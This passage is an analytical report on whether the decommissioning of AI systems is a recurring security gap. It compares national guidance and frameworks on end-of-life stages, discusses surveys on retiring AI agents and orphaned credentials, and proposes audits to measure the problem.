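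2. The people who ran and monitored the system move on to other work.
3. Security guidance has little on retirement, so organizations get few reminders of what to clean up.
4. Weaknesses therefore build up after retirement, and the same ones recur in many organizations.

The conclusion that retirement is a recurring security gap doesn't follow if ordinary IT routines already handle whatever the guidance leaves out. "Gap" could also refer to the guidance, to what organizations do, or to the resulting harm. There is plenty of evidence about guidance, little about practice and almost none about harm.

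### What attackers can use, and who would notice

Some retained artifacts clearly keep their value. A customer's account number is as sensitive a year after retirement as it was before. A password is useful until somebody changes it. SC Media's *Survey* reports that 92% of firms don't change their programs' secrets every 90 days, so a retired job's password could easily still work months later.

*A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) gives decommissioning its own stage because retired systems can leave behind old weights from which attackers can extract data, API keys that still work, and model names that strangers can claim. The list comes from earlier research, and the paper does not measure how common any of the three is.

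The evidence that owners leave is weaker. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that reviewers should look for ways a system could fail at each of seven stages, ending with retirement. They warn that knowledge of how to recognize a system's failures may disappear along with the system. At the bank, the engineers who remember the planted letters may have left by the time a customer produces a letter promising six months to appeal. The argument is plausible, but the paper has no data on how often such knowledge is lost.

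Missing owners are also a problem before retirement. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) describes a survey that asked who is responsible when an AI agent takes an unintended action. Of the organizations surveyed, 28% named security or IT, 25% named development or engineering, 18% named business or product owners, and 15% were unsure, even though the agents were still in use. An account at the bank that has no owner in the first year will still have none in the third, and retirement only removes the last people who might have noticed.

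### Which frameworks have an end-of-life stage

Batzolis and colleagues compared 12 earlier frameworks and studies and found that only two cover the life cycle through decommissioning. Retirement is probably less neglected than that count suggests, because several of the 12 sort attacks or developers' problems by type and were never meant to describe a life cycle. Batzolis and colleagues also made the comparison to show what a new model would add.

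The two are ETSI EN 304 223 and *A multilayer framework for good cybersecurity practices for AI*, which Polemi and Praça (2023) wrote for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They acknowledge that ENISA's two previous studies of AI security did not fully cover the life cycle from concept to decommissioning.

The table compares seven pieces of guidance that a security team might use. They include two from 2023, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the guidelines that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published with partner agencies. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* followed in January 2025. The newest is *Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, which Ireland's NCSC (NCSC-IE) published in 2026.

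| Guidance | How it divides the work | End-of-life stage? | What it has on retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's framework | Four functions: govern, map, measure, manage | No stages at all | An outcome on decommissioning systems safely, under "govern" |
| UK NCSC guidelines | Design; development; deployment; operation and maintenance | No | No section of its own |
| RAND | Design, develop, deploy, operate | No | One of 15 groups of controls |
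| UK government code | Design, development, deployment, maintenance, end of life | Yes | One of 13 principles |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | The same five phases | Yes | Two of 72 provisions |
| Australia's *AI system lifecycle* | Discover, operate, retire | Yes | One activity, decommissioning |
| NCSC-IE | The same five phases as ETSI | Yes | Nine of 77 questions |

Guidance without a retirement stage may still cover retirement elsewhere, as RAND's and NIST's guidance does. RAND's table of controls lists "decommissioning and lifecycle documentation" under both "design" and "operate". A team that followed RAND's advice would therefore plan for decommissioning at the start, which is when the bank needs to number its letters and set deletion dates.

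Counting stages is also a poor way to measure how much attention a framework gives to retirement. Retirement is one of three stages in the Australian diagram and one of 32 in the model by Batzolis and colleagues, but each names it once. The UK code acknowledges that international frameworks don't agree on what makes up the AI life cycle.

Counting provisions is a little better. EN 304 223 has 26 on design, 31 on development, five on deployment, eight on maintenance and two on end of life, so retirement gets about 3%. But deployment gets only 7%, and few people would call deployment a neglected stage. Some provisions listed under other phases also help at retirement. For example, the standard requires an inventory of assets and the connections between them, where the bank's engineers would see that the backup job writes to the bucket they are about to delete.

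The standard's definition of threat modeling may do more harm than the low count. ETSI defines it as identifying and addressing threats to a system "during its design and development phases". A team that followed this definition would stop threat modeling long before retirement. The standard's rule on new or changed settings might lead the team to resume, but only if the team decided that switching off a service counts as changing a setting.

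### How the guidance has changed

The UK code shows that guidance had a gap on retirement and that the gap has begun to close. The government's May 2024 draft had 12 principles, none of them on end of life. According to the UK government's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025), 123 people and organizations replied, and support for including each of the 12 principles ranged from 83% to 90%. When the government asked what was missing, end of life was among the less common suggestions, raised by fewer than 15% of respondents. The government still added a 13th principle to cover it, partly to align with international definitions of the life cycle.

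The UK government then took its code to ETSI as the basis for a standard, EN 304 223, and Ireland's guidance draws mainly on that standard. Three of the four "yes" answers in the table therefore result from one UK government decision, so they are weak evidence that several countries independently recognized the problem.

ETSI also lists related publications at the start of most of its principles. It lists the NCSC's 2023 guidelines under seven of them, but lists nothing under the end-of-life principle. There may have been little earlier guidance to cite. The omission may also be an oversight, since NIST's framework already had its outcome on decommissioning, and ETSI lists nothing under its deployment principle either.

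Ireland's guidance covers retirement in much more detail than ETSI's two provisions. It has nine questions on the subject, about 12% of its total. They cover, for instance, whether the organization has revoked every credential and service account, whether third parties have confirmed in writing that they removed their copies, and whether the disposal plan includes model weights, system prompts and stored embeddings. A bank that answered all nine honestly would identify most of the remnants.

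It is too early to know whether any of this has changed what organizations do. The UK code is voluntary and Ireland's guidance is advisory. National standards bodies had until September 30, 2026, to publish or endorse EN 304 223.

### What organizations report about their own practice

The most direct evidence comes from *Autonomous but Not Controlled*, a survey about AI agents by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. Only 21% of organizations had a formal process for decommissioning agents, and 19% were highly confident that they fully retired them. By comparison, 68% reviewed their agents' permissions and 59% had clearly documented what the agents were for.

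This contrast supports the claim better than the 21% alone because it suggests that organizations handle retirement worse than earlier tasks, rather than handling everything badly. But Token Security, which sells security for AI agents, commissioned the survey, as the Cloud Security Alliance acknowledges in its announcement. The questions were also about agents, so the answers may not apply to a bank's checkpoints and training sets. A small company without a formal process may still close its accounts properly.

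Some of the 19% of organizations that trusted their retirement process may have been too optimistic. In the same survey, 68% reported high confidence that they could see all their agents, but 82% had discovered unknown ones in the past year. If both figures describe the same respondents, at least half of all respondents were confident despite such a discovery.

The survey also covered harm, including data exposure and financial losses, but the published figures do not separate retired agents from working ones. Nobody appears to have surveyed the orphaned accounts of retired AI systems, so the nearest substitute is Veza's count of former employees who still have active credentials.

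### Incident records that cannot show retirement

Nobody has published what share of AI security incidents involve retired systems, or what share of retired systems have such an incident. The attacks using reused model names and abandoned buckets were demonstrations by researchers, so they show that such attacks are possible but not how often they happen.

Existing studies can't easily fill this gap because of how they sort their data. In *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) collected 93 threats, with 26 from MITRE ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from research papers. The paper describes a life cycle of 19 stages that ends with "archival & decommissioning", but groups them into five phases for analysis: data preparation, pre-training, fine-tuning, alignment, and deployment.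 None of these phases covers decommissioning, so a threat to a retired model has to go under another heading.

Adding a sixth phase would not have solved the problem. Foundjem and colleagues assigned each vulnerability to the earliest phase at which someone could trigger it. They classified the flaw in PyTorch's safer loading setting under pre-training, although it also affects archived checkpoints. Under that rule, retirement would get only the threats that could not occur at any earlier stage, and most of the bank's threats would not qualify. A forgotten password, for example, was a danger from the day someone created it.

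### The objection that live systems suffer more attacks

Foundjem and colleagues name testing, inference, training and data collection as the phases that attackers target most. Their method could not have identified retirement as one of them, but even without their data, it is plausible that attackers target retired systems less. A public chatbot is easier to find than a checkpoint in a bank's storage, and an attacker can start probing it right away.

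However, more incidents do not mean a higher risk for each system. In an invented example, a country has 950 live AI systems and 50 retired ones whose parts still exist, and a database records 100 incidents in a year.

| | Live systems | Retired systems |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | 950 | 50 |
| Recorded incidents | 95 | 5 |
| Recorded incidents per 100 systems | 10 | 10 |
| Share of incidents that anyone notices | 80% | 20% |
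| Actual incidents | About 119 | 25 |
| Actual incidents per 100 systems | 12.5 | 50 |

Live systems account for 95% of the recorded incidents, but live and retired systems have the same recorded rate. If people also miss most incidents on unmonitored systems, a retired system is four times as likely as a live one to have an incident. Different assumptions could reverse this result, so the missing base rate matters a great deal.

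Even in this example, live systems have almost five times as many incidents in total, so a security team with limited time would be right to spend most of it on them. The objection is a good guide to priorities, but it does not show that retired systems are safe.

### The objection that this is ordinary IT disposal

A bank that retires its payroll software also has to close accounts, cancel scheduled jobs and wipe drives. Polemi and Praça recommend treating AI security as an addition to an organization's existing IT security. They cite a study of 139 people who work with machine learning in industry, in which most reported attacks involved ordinary infrastructure. Only 2.1% reported evasion and 1.4% reported poisoning. NCSC-IE acknowledges that many of its recommended measures are not specific to AI.

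The objection is largely correct about the bank's jobs, accounts, endpoint and storage addresses, which are the remnants an intruder could use most easily. It is weaker for checkpoints and embeddings, which an ordinary disposal checklist may not treat as customer data. The sensible remedy is to add them to the bank's existing checklist, since a separate process for AI would be another task that nobody owns.

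The objection explains where the weakness comes from but does not show that organizations have dealt with it. Veza's figures suggest that ordinary IT routines often leave accounts open even when the HR department knows who has left.

### Data that would settle the matter

Auditors could measure this gap directly instead of relying on surveys. They would randomly sample AI systems retired six months earlier, then check whether old passwords still worked, jobs still ran, endpoints still responded, and copies of the weights had an owner. The sample would not have to be huge. If 20 of 100 systems had a working account, the true share would probably be between 12% and 28%.

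The comparison groups would matter more than the sample size. The auditors should run the same checks on ordinary software that the same organizations have retired. If it left just as many working accounts behind, the problem would be IT disposal in general. They should also check live AI systems for accounts without owners. If those were equally common, retirement would not be the cause.

To show whether retirement is a recurring security gap, incident databases would need to record whether the system had been retired at the time of the attack. They would also need to record separately the stages at which the weakness was introduced, exploited and detected, and the stage at which it caused harm. To turn those counts into rates, researchers would need an estimate of how many retired systems have artifacts that are still kept. That estimate may be the hardest to get, because organizations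 rarely have a reason to publish the number.

Researchers also need to test whether better guidance leads to better practice. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) rates national policies on decommissioning at five levels, from no consideration to a comprehensive framework that includes data retention. *AI Debris* (2026) argues that decommissioning should itself be a measurable stage, and warns of "paper compliance", in which governance looks strong in documents but does not work. Researchers could compare a country's score with what auditors find there, before and after the rules change. If scores rose but auditors kept finding as many working passwords as before, a lack of guidance would be a poor explanation for the gap.
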